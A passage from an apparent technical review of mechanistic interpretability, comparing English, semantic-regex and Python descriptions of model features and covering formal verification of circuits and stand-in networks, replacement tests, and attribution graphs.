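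Weights can also show a feature's effect on the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the same comparison as VocabProj to find the tokens that a feature promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for instance, promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They also compare the direction that detects the feature with the model's representations of input tokens. Neither comparison needs any text.

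Liu and Deng count a feature as having a readable token meaning if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models passed on the output side. The exact share means little, because the researchers set each cut-off at the median of one chosen layer. The spelling test also penalises categories such as colours, whose names are spelled differently. The pattern across layers was more robust, with higher shares in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

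In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had a readable effect on the output, while over half did in the last layer. On the input side, the share of readable features was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Many of the early features recognise particular input tokens, so looking only at output weights would miss their meaning.

To check that output weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng removed features one at a time and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The change was larger than for a comparable feature without a readable meaning in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the features without a readable meaning. They measured this on the prompt that activates each feature most strongly, so typical effects are probably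 smaller.

Weights alone don't show how often a rule matters. They can contain a rule for two features that never occur in the same text. They also don't show which other features will be active at the same position, which can change the attention score. For example, a rule for a pair like "If ... then" might fail when the two words are far apart, if features that represent position lower the score. Friedman and colleagues' second ranking method addresses part of this problem by using some text to decide which rules matter. It found more of the real activations with fewer rules, but with lower precision.

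Token lists, whether they come from weights or from examples, also leave out features that act mainly on attention. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which positions the next layer's heads draw information from without matching any recognisable token on the input or output side. A rule for such a feature would have to name the head it affects and the positions it makes that head attend to more or less, and semantic regexes have no component for either.

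## What can a machine check about an explanation, and what can it prove?

A rule or pattern helps an auditor only if someone can check whether it is right. A machine can check a description in five ways. From weakest to strongest, it can test whether the description is grammatical, is consistent with other descriptions, predicts a unit's activity on data, predicts what happens when someone changes that activity, and holds for every input in some set. English descriptions do as well as formal ones on some of these checks. The "p.m." feature in GPT-2 Small, with its semantic regex `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, is a convenient test case.

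### Grammar and consistency

A parser accepts this pattern and would reject it if a bracket were missing. This catches syntax errors by the model that wrote the description, but `[:field fruit:][:symbol p.m.:]` is equally grammatical, so parsing can't show whether a description fits the feature. English descriptions can't be checked this way, which is only a small disadvantage.

Comparing descriptions is more useful. Suppose another feature has the description `[:symbol p.m.:]`. Every text that matches the longer pattern also matches this one, because the longer pattern only adds a condition. A program can derive this without a definition of "time". As with the classes of cities, a text that activates only the feature for "p.m." times would show that one of the descriptions is wrong.

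The program cannot derive whether `[:field time:]` and `[:field hour:]` cover the same phrases without axioms that relate the two words, which an ontology would provide. A language model could compare two English labels and would often be right, but its conclusion would not follow logically from the labels, and rewording them might change the answer.

### Testing predictions with a judge model

Boggust and colleagues point out that semantic regexes do not form a regular language, because they match meanings as well as characters. An ordinary pattern matcher therefore cannot run them. To test the pattern on text, a judge model has to decide which phrases count as times, and `[:field time:]` matches whatever it accepts. English labels depend on the judge in the same way, so they do about as well on this kind of check.

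A judge's occasional mistakes can make an accurate description look imprecise, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, its description is exactly right, and the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of both active and inactive passages. The judge will accept 99 of the active passages, but also 999 of the inactive ones. The description will appear to have a precision of about 9 per cent, although its real precision is 100 per cent.

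A partly formal pattern could reduce this problem. A program can first search for the exact string "p.m.", which the pattern requires, and send only the passages that contain it to the judge. If 200 passages contain the string and 100 of them are inactive, the judge will wrongly accept about one of the inactive ones, and the apparent precision rises to 99 per cent. The English label also mentions "p.m.", but a program cannot determine from its wording whether the string is necessary. The Python version of the description needs no judge.

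Interventions test how a feature affects the model's output, but the "p.m." pattern only describes when the feature fires. If turning the feature up made the model write about dinner, the pattern would get a low faithfulness score even if it were right about every input. An English description could add a clause about dinner, but semantic regexes have no component for effects. A program that outputs a number can be tested further than either, because it allows a replacement test.

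### What a proof needs

These tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof can cover every input in a set, but every term in the theorem must have an exact definition. "Time" has no exact definition here, so nobody could state the theorem for the semantic regex or the English label. For the Python program, the theorem might be that for every text of 20 tokens, the feature is active if and only if the program returns true. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁹⁴ such texts. That is too many to test, so a proof would have to work from the model's weights.

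*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for image classifiers. Proving that a network recognises dogs would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Robustness is much easier to define, since it only means that small changes to an input do not change the answer much. Existing proofs therefore tend to avoid concepts like "dog" and "time" and refer to things that already have exact meanings, such as a network's own inputs, its activations or the output of another network.

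### Proofs about hidden units

*An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) proved statements about single hidden units in a network whose inputs all have exact meanings. The network solves one of the MONK's problems, a set of small benchmark tasks from 1991 about imaginary robots. Each robot has six properties, such as head shape and jacket colour, which the network receives as 17 inputs that are each 0 or 1. The network has three hidden units and one output, and it learned to recognise without error the robots whose jacket is red or whose head and body have the same shape.

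The researchers translated the network into a description logic with degrees. Every unit becomes a class, and a robot belongs to that class to the degree that it activates the unit. If units *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on feed unit *C* with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, every robot *x* must satisfy

*C*(*x*) = φ(*w*₁*D*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*D*₂(*x*) + …),

where φ is the unit's activation function, with values between 0 and 1. Reasoning with arbitrary degrees can be undecidable, so the researchers rounded each degree to one of *n* + 1 levels: 0, 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on up to 1. A solver then checked whether the robots that activate a unit most strongly all fit a given description. It confirmed these three:

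- *h1*: the jacket is red, or neither the head nor the body is round.
- *h2*: the jacket is red, or neither the head nor the body is octagonal.
- *h3*: the jacket is not red, or the head or the body is square.

These results don't depend on a judge or a sample. Only 432 robots are possible, so the solver can cover them all. It also confirmed the rule for the output in under ten seconds and rejected versions of that rule that left out one condition, such as the condition about red jackets.

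The proofs cover only the robots that activate a unit at its highest level, and the rounding determines how many robots do. With *n* = 1, every activation above 0.5 counts as the highest level, whereas with *n* = 9 only those above about 0.94 do. The three descriptions held for every *n* the researchers tried. But for a network trained on another MONK's problem, one statement about the output failed with *n* = 1 and held with *n* = 5.

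The proofs also go in only one direction. Every robot that strongly activates *h3* fits its description, but a robot can fit the description without activating *h3*. The descriptions are so broad that 252 of the 432 robots fit the one for *h1* and 384 fit the one for *h3*. The proof about *h3* therefore rules out strong activation for only one robot in nine.

### Rules about activations

The inputs to larger networks are often pixels, which mean little individually, so *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) uses conditions on neurons instead. The tool records a layer's activations on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from those activations. Each branch that leads to a single answer becomes a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network answers 2". A solver then searches for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a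 different answer. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the rule.

The solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 in a small classifier of handwritten digits. It spent 20 minutes on a rule about the digit 2, in a layer of 32 neurons, and ruled out six of the nine wrong answers but ran out of time on the other three.

The rule for 5 is less impressive than it sounds. It concerns a layer of ten neurons, apparently the network's scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and the scores for eight of the other digits to be below 1,779. The rule itself therefore guarantees that 5 outscores those eight digits, and only the comparison with 9 needs further proof. The proof also covers only the range of values found in training images that satisfy the rule. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks this range, if necessary to a single image.

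Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, but they only tested these rules on data. One rule for recognising CLIP's mistakes was always right on the training images but right for only 36 per cent of the new images it applied to. The rule sets thresholds for three neurons, including number 139,445. Such a rule has a completely fixed meaning, but it doesn't describe what neuron 139,445 responds to.

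### How closely a stand-in network matches a layer

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders raise a question that involves no human concept at all, namely how closely they match the layer that they stand in for. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this precise. Let *M* be what the layer computes, *S* the stand-in network and *H* a set of activation lists. *S* is δ-equivalent to *M* on *H* if, for every *h* in *H*,

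‖*M*(*h*) − *S*(*h*)‖∞ ≤ δ.

The left side is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two outputs. For a transcoder, *M* is the feed-forward block. For a sparse autoencoder, which only has to copy its input, *M*(*h*) = *h*.

Ladner and Althoff construct *H* by paraphrasing a sentence in several ways and recording, for each version, the list of activations at one layer for a chosen word. *H* is the smallest box that contains all of these lists. It also contains infinitely many other lists, including many that real text may never produce.

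Their verifier uses reachability analysis. It follows the whole box through both networks and computes a set that contains every possible difference between the outputs. Linear steps are easy to follow. At each nonlinear step, the verifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines, so the set may include differences that can't occur, but it still contains all those that can.

As an invented example, suppose the layer computes max(0, *x*), the stand-in computes *x*/2 + 0.3, and the input *x* is a single number between −1 and 1. On this range, max(0, *x*) always lies between *x*/2 and *x*/2 + 0.5. Subtracting the stand-in leaves a difference between −0.3 and 0.2, so the two are δ-equivalent with δ = 0.3. If the verifier bounded each output separately, it would get a range of 0 to 1 for the layer and −0.2 to 0.8 for the stand-in, and could prove nothing better than δ = 1.2.

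A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on δ. If it finds a difference of 0.25 somewhere in the box, no δ below 0.25 can be correct. In GPT-2, both the upper and lower limits were higher in later layers, so the stand-ins for those layers are less accurate, not just harder to verify. The median check took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff propose to link such results block by block into a guarantee for a whole model, but have not yet done so.

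### What happens to the features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff also measured how many of the 20 strongest features stay the same under paraphrase, using nine sets of stand-in networks for five models. They scored the overlap as intersection over union, averaged over layers. The score ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 for the smallest change, replacing one word with a synonym, and from 0.13 to 0.54 when a language model rephrased the sentence. The lowest score in each range was for GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, and these scores correspond to about 11 and 5 shared features out of 20. The paper also reports drops of 73 and 95 per cent, but these are for the worst layer of the same autoencoders.

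These figures come from a search for the worst point in the box, so they do not show the effect of an actual paraphrase. The paper's main example is a sentence asking how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B have biological labels, such as "mold growth and health implications". A permitted paraphrase replaces "someone" with "somebody". A search of the box for a point that suppresses the four biological features found one where none of them is among the top eight. This is a warning for auditors who rely on such features, but it does not show that the word "somebody" has this effect.

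The researchers then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible differences. This made the proved bound about 90 per cent tighter, but the median bound was still around 50, while the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centre in each direction. For very small boxes, which extended only 0.01, retraining loosened the median bound from 11 to 30.

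The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the top 20. It computes the exact range of each feature's pre-activation strength over the box. A feature is sure to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test, even after retraining.

The cause may be GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the one-word paraphrases, so Ladner and Althoff attribute the result to the model's fragility. If a paraphrase changes the model's computation, a stand-in network whose features stayed the same would be less faithful.

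Even a very small δ would not show that the labels are right, because the proof concerns how well the autoencoder reproduces the layer's activations, and the labels are a language model's summaries of activating text. On the original sentence about culturing a sample, for example, one of the eight strongest features is labeled "copyright / licensing". The proof also doesn't show that the list of features is complete. Ladner and Althoff warn that a stand-in network with too few features may never represent something unsafe that the model computes.

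### Circuits that provably match the model

The claim that a circuit does the same as the whole model also compares two networks, so a verifier can check it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two guarantees of this kind:

- Input robustness: for every input within a small distance of some given inputs, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most δ. Everything outside the circuit has a constant value, such as zero.
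- Patching robustness: for the given inputs, the outputs differ by at most δ even if the parts outside the circuit take any values that they could take on inputs from a whole region.

To check either guarantee, the researchers joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and used an existing verifier to determine whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. Their program starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping each removal that the verifier proves harmless. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but tested each removal only on sample inputs. The table shows the results for input robustness, averaged over 100 circuits per dataset.

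| Dataset | Components, sampling | Robust circuits, sampling | Components, proof | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the circuits from the proof method are robust, and they are only slightly larger than those from the sampling method. The sampling method found each circuit in less than half a second, but most of its circuits fail somewhere in the region. This is a good reason to distrust circuits that researchers have tested only on examples.

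But the guarantees are narrow. They cover slight changes to a few images, not all images of a traffic sign. The networks are small image classifiers from verification competitions, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. A circuit is also only a list of neurons or filters, and the proof shows that they are enough to reproduce the output, but not what any of them does.

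### Why circuit questions are hard

Better software may not make these checks fast. Ladner and Althoff note that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so researchers do not expect any method to be fast on every network. Checking a circuit is at least as hard. If a circuit has no components and always gives the same output, checking that it matches the network means checking that the network's output stays within δ of a constant, which is an ordinary verification problem.

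Finding the smallest circuit is also difficult, because a network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, and removing components one at a time can stop at a circuit that isn't the smallest. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six components whose outputs are *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and 0. Here ⊕ is exclusive or, under which two equal terms cancel. The network combines all six with ⊕, so its output is *x*₂. A circuit with *x*₂ and both copies of *x*₁ also outputs *x*₂, and removing any one of the three changes the output. But removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves a single component that still outputs *x*₂.

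Several weaker guarantees are possible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who analysed the computational complexity of circuit discovery in 2025, defined a quasi-minimal circuit as one with at least one component it cannot work without. Hadad and colleagues explain that a program can find such a circuit with a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Ensuring that no single component can be removed may require a number of checks that grows with the square of the size.

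A stronger result is possible if adding components can never break a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit has both of their guarantees and the regions meet certain conditions. Removing components one at a time then cannot get stuck as it did in the example, because once no single component can be removed, no group can be either. A smaller circuit made of different components may still exist. Finding the smallest one means solving the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, although modern solvers can often solve it in practice. In their experiments, they used this approach mainly to calculate a lower limit on the circuit's size, and some of their circuits reached it.

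### Explanations that shorten a proof

A proof can also measure how good an explanation is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers and uses explanations of the models to shorten the proofs. Each model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and is trained to name the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no feed-forward block and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 such models, with an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent.

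The explanation of the model's method has two steps. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as the next smaller one. The head then copies the number that gets the most attention. To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed accuracy from a model's weights, and they proved mathematically that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. For any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, the programs use the worst case.

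| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of each path | 2 million | 70.2% |

Running the model on every input gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding. The evidence for an explanation is therefore how much computation it saves and how little it lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing the proof and found that shorter proofs seem to need more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. A poor simplification can make the guarantee worthless, as with one short proof that guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million.

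This test needs no judge model, and it penalises an explanation for everything it leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to assess any explanation of a model's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. But the test requires an exact definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a helpful reply.

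Gross and colleagues think the main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is the parts that look like noise. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each change a score by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, the total change will typically be about 0.1, but a proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign and the total is 1. These worst-case errors grow from one component to the next, so the guarantee can become useless even if the actual noise is small.

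## What happens when an explanation replaces the part it describes?

For models too large for such proofs, a replacement test is probably the strictest check available. Researchers replace many units at once and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token.

### Why false alarms matter more here

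Suppose a feature fires on one token in a thousand, and its description covers those tokens plus an equal number of others. Half of the tokens it covers are inactive, so its IoU is 0.5. But these are only about 0.1 per cent of all inactive tokens, so balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive tokens, falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran this check on 18 measures by adding random inputs to correct descriptions until each description covered twice as many. IoU fell noticeably for over 99 per cent of the neurons tested, but balanced accuracy did so for only 54 per cent. Correlation passed the check on a random sample of inputs but failed when half the sample consisted of the strongest examples, as in the original scores for GPT-2 XL.

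Overly broad descriptions make a replacement test harder to pass, because the test requires a prediction for every feature at every token. Even if the false-alarm rate looks negligible for one feature, false alarms add up across the tens of thousands of features in a layer.

### A layer rewritten in English

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) rewrote part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model.

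1. They trained a transcoder to stand in for the layer's feed-forward block. It has 32,768 features and keeps only the 32 strongest at each token.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence English description of each feature.
3. Llama 3 8B read each description together with a text and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token fitted. The prediction was the average rating, weighted by the probability that Llama gave to each number.
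4. The researchers calibrated these predictions, kept the 32 highest, and used the transcoder's own decoder to turn them into an output for the layer.

The English descriptions replaced the half of the transcoder that detects features, while the half that turns features into an output stayed the same.

On 10,000 texts, the loss rose about as much as when the researchers set the layer's output to zero. The rewritten model did about as well as an early version of Pythia that had seen 10 to 15 per cent of the training data. The transcoder caused part of this damage, since even with the real feature strengths, the model only matched a version trained on 25 per cent of the data. A sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

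Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the features and left the rest at their real strengths. The result was only slightly better than setting the replaced features to zero when they chose the features with the best detection scores, and worse when they chose features at random. Predicting that the replaced features never fire would therefore have worked about as well as using the English descriptions.

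The main cause was low specificity, the share of inactive features that Llama correctly judged to be inactive. At any token, about 32,736 of the 32,768 features are inactive. A specificity of 99 per cent would give

0.01 × 32,736 ≈ 327

false alarms, ten times the number of features that are really active. The specificity that Paulo and Belrose observed was around 80 per cent, which gives about 6,500.

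Keeping only the 32 highest predictions doesn't solve the problem. If the ratings could not separate real detections from false alarms, about three of the 32 would be right at 99 per cent specificity, and usually none at 80 per cent. The ratings do contain some information, so the real figures should be better. But specificity would have to be about 99.9 per cent for false alarms not to outnumber active features.

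### What calibration costs

Without calibration, the rewritten model did about as badly as one that had barely been trained, and replacing even 20 per cent of the features ruined its performance. Llama predicted strong activations far too often. Paulo and Belrose corrected this with quantile normalisation. For each feature, this method ranks Llama's predictions over a sample of texts and converts them to match the distribution of the feature's real activation strengths. If a feature is active at one token in a thousand, only the top thousandth of the predictions stay above zero.

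This removes many false alarms, but also some correct detections whose ratings were too low. It also takes a lot of computation. Rating 32,768 features on 10,000 texts took about 327 million predictions, and 10,000 texts is still a small sample. An average feature is active at one token in 1,024, so it fires only about ten times in that sample, and its cut-off depends on roughly the ten highest ratings. With 1,000 texts, the loss was much worse.

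Calibration also supplies information that the English descriptions lack. Measurements of the real feature provide its firing frequency and strength, so the description only determines which texts rank highest.

When Paulo and Belrose calibrated against the features' real strengths on the test texts themselves, using the descriptions did work better than setting the output to zero. This calibration gives the method an unfair advantage because it reveals how often each feature fires in the test, though not where. Still, the result suggests that the descriptions contain something useful. They expect calibrating on 100,000 texts to have a similar effect, but lacked the resources to try it.

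They conclude that the explanations need more detail, and suggest writing them from pairs of very similar features so that the differences stand out. That may be right, but the experiment can't show whether the false alarms come from vague descriptions or from Llama 3 8B's limited ability to apply them. A stronger model might raise fewer false alarms with the same descriptions.

English can carry much more information about a model's activations than these one-sentence descriptions did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a list of activations in English and another to rebuild the list from that text. The rebuilt lists accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. But the first model writes a new text of up to about 500 tokens for every list, so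 the method doesn't test any fixed claim about what a unit responds to. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the text is true or useful. The texts sometimes contain false claims about the input, and Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that reconstruction kept improving late in training while the texts became less informative on some tests.

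### Attention heads rewritten in Python

Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with Python programs. They recorded each head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and gave a language model a summary of the pattern. The model wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a predicted weight for every pair of tokens. The researchers then showed the model the sentences on which its program did best and worst, and let it revise the program once. The 1,664 final programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

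The researchers scored programs by IoU. For attention weights, this is the sum over all token pairs of the smaller of the real and predicted weights, divided by the sum of the larger. Each token's weights add up to one in both patterns, so an IoU of *J* means that the two patterns agree on a share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of the attention. For an IoU of 0.69, that share is 82 per cent.

The researchers then matched each head with the best program from the whole collection, even if the language model had written it for another head. The main text and the appendix give different averages for these best programs, and the paper does not explain why.

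| Model | Heads | IoU, head's own program | IoU, best program (main text) | IoU, best program (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | not tested | 0.79 | not given |

The fourth model, BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, had the lowest scores.

The best program was one written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent for TinyLlama, so a head's own program was the best for only six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. Assigning the programs at random would also match about one head with its own program. The language model therefore seems to have learned little about individual heads from the examples, at least for TinyLlama. It produced general patterns, such as attending to the first token, from which a search could pick the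 closest.

### Perplexity and the two controls

In the replacement test, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' real weights with the programs' weights, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing 25 per cent of the heads raised perplexity by 16 per cent in the best case. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this adds about 0.15 to the loss. The test used TinyStories again, so it doesn't show how well the programs work on harder text.

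One control gave each head a program from the wrong category, for instance a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token. Replacing the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent. Performance therefore depends on the pattern used, so the good programs must capture something about these heads.

The other control set each head's contribution to zero. This did less damage than using a wrong program, just as removing random features in the Pythia experiment did less damage than replacing them. A head with a wrong program still moves information, but from the wrong positions. Removing heads did more damage than replacing them with the best programs at every level for GPT-2 and Llama. For TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been removed or replaced.

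### Heads that the model hardly needs

Hayes and colleagues suggest a simple and probably correct explanation for TinyLlama's result. When no token is relevant, a head still has to put its attention somewhere, and many heads put most of it on the first token, which contributes little. A one-line program can describe such a head almost perfectly, so its IoU is high and it is among the first to be replaced.

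Other studies confirm that models contain many heads of this kind. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) removed the heads that attend most to the first token. In Gemma 3 4B, removing 12.5 per cent of the heads lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks only from 0.648 to 0.641. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 25 per cent lowered it from 0.673 to 0.631, although perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including Llama 3.2 3B, and chose which heads to remove separately for each input. It could remove over 12 per cent on average while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within one percentage point of the original.

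This weakens another result from Hayes and colleagues. They report that programs can replace 30 to 40 per cent of heads without significantly lowering accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But removing the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Each benchmark score also uses only 200 questions, so its standard error is up to 3.5 percentage points. The perplexity results are better evidence because they show a difference between replacing heads and removing them when far fewer heads are changed, at least for GPT-2 and Llama.

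A useful third control would have been to replace each head's attention with its average pattern over many texts. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did this in BERT and two similar models. They could replace half of the attention patterns with little or no loss in performance, and replacing all of them lowered it by only 8 per cent on average. In one of the models, the average patterns worked much better than zeros. Its score on a test of recognising names was 0.92 with real attention, 0.89 with the average patterns and 0.57 with zeros. These scores come from classifiers trained on top of the altered models, which may have compensated for some of the damage. Still, a program could beat removal just by reproducing a head's average pattern, without capturing how its attention depends on the text.

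### The programs explain where, but not what

Hayes and colleagues' programs supply only the attention weights. The model's own matrices still extract the information from each position and write it into the output.

A program could match a previous-token head's attention perfectly without showing whether the head copies the token's identity, its part of speech or something else. The later head in the induction circuit depends on what is copied. A successful replacement therefore shows that the program describes which tokens the head attends to, which is only part of the head's function.

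### Why the two experiments don't compare English with code

These results don't show that Python is better than English for this purpose, because the experiments differ in almost every other way. Paulo and Belrose had to predict which 32 of 32,768 features were active. Hayes and colleagues had to divide a fixed amount of attention among the tokens of a short story, and many heads give most of it to the first token. A language model interpreted the English descriptions and made mistakes, while a computer ran the programs exactly as written. Each English description was written once, whereas each program was revised and then competed with the programs for other heads. The models and test texts also differed.

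Semantic regexes fall between the two, but nobody seems to have run a replacement test on them. The faithfulness score that Boggust and colleagues used is the closest to such a test, but it doesn't require a description to predict how strongly a feature activates.

Semantic regexes might do better in a replacement test than they did in the comparison with English. Searching for exact strings first, as with "p.m.", would prevent many false alarms. Narrow descriptions may also do less harm here, because a missed activation only leaves a feature at zero. But semantic regexes can also be too broad. For example, `[:field musician:]`, which describes a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, also covers the word "guitarist".

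### A fairer comparison

A fair experiment would describe the same units in each language. Transcoder features would suit this better than attention heads, because a judge model can rate one token against an English description much more easily than assign weights to thousands of token pairs. It would be sensible to choose the features as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does. This 2026 paper tests the 100 features whose removal does the most damage and 100 random ones, so that features that hardly affect the model don't dominate the result. It also tests descriptions on inputs where a similar feature fires but the described one doesn't. Whoever writes the descriptions should also see examples like these, since they show which inputs a description must exclude.

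The same language model should write all the descriptions, from the same examples and with the same number of revisions. To separate the effect of the language from the effect of the reader, the experiment needs at least these versions:

- an English description, which a judge model applies to each text
- a semantic regex, with a program matching the exact strings and the judge deciding the rest
- a Python program, which a computer runs
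- the same Python program, which the judge reads and applies without running it
- the English description, which a language model translates into Python once, without seeing the feature's activations, and a computer then runs.

All versions should use the same calibration method, fitted on separate text. The controls should include the feature's average strength and a description of a different feature. Researchers could then report the share of the lost performance that each description restores,

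(*L*₀ − *L*) / (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ),

where *L* is the loss with the predicted strengths, *L*ᵣ the loss with the real ones, and *L*₀ the loss with either zeros or average strengths, whichever is lower. A perfect description scores 1, one that is no better than a constant scores 0, and a harmful one has a negative score.

With 200 features and 100,000 texts, each version that requires the judge would take up to 20 million predictions, about 6 per cent of what Paulo and Belrose needed for calibration. This would still test false alarms demandingly, since at 80 per cent specificity 200 features would produce about 40 false alarms at every token.

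If Python beat English only when a computer ran it, and English translated into code did equally well, the advantage would come from exact execution. Researchers could keep writing in English and translate afterwards. If Python also beat the translated English, writing in code would itself have produced better descriptions. If English with a judge beat every program, many of the features would probably depend on meanings that are hard to capture in a short program.

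## Can explanations of parts be combined into an account of a circuit?

In a replacement test, the model's own weights carry each unit's result to the next unit. An account of a circuit has to explain these connections too. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, describe a circuit simple enough to show what this takes. It belongs to a small transformer that reads a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the row a, x, b, x, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The circuit has two parts:

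- A feed-forward block receives a letter and passes on 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
- An attention head receives these ones and zeros and passes on their average over all positions so far.

The two descriptions together are enough to predict the output for any row of letters, because the second starts from exactly what the first ends with. The labels "fires on x" and "attends equally to all positions so far" would be just as accurate, but they couldn't be combined this way, because neither includes what the head copies.

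Most of the descriptions covered so far have this gap. Semantic regexes, formulas over named concepts and standard English labels describe only a unit's inputs, and the Python programs for attention heads describe only where a head attends. VocabProj describes a feature's effect on the next word, which doesn't determine its effect on a later feature. The rules that Friedman and colleagues read from attention weights come closest to filling the gap, because they connect named input features to an output feature, but each rule covers only one head.

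A term must also mean the same thing in every description. If one feature is described as detecting "times" and the next as responding to "times", but "times" includes "noon" only in the first description, the combined account fails on "noon". Giving each term a fixed meaning would help even if each English label were clear enough on its own.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an account has five steps, and each is right for 90 per cent of inputs. If the errors are independent, all five steps are right for

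0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent of inputs. With ten steps the figure is 35 per cent. For five steps to be right together 90 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time.

Real errors may not be independent. The account is right 90 per cent of the time if the five steps always fail on the same inputs, and 50 per cent of the time if no two steps ever fail together. The final answer can also be right when a step is wrong, since some errors make no difference or cancel out, but in that case the right answer doesn't support the account.

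### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which measure the connections between features directly. Each graph traces a single prompt through a transcoder-based replacement model. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs from four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. It then computes the direct effect of each token, feature and error node on each later feature and on the output.

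The attention patterns and normalisation values are fixed for the prompt, so these effects add. Suppose feature A has a strength of 3 and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the input of feature B. A then contributes 1.5. If B's total input is 2, the other 0.5 comes from elsewhere in the graph.

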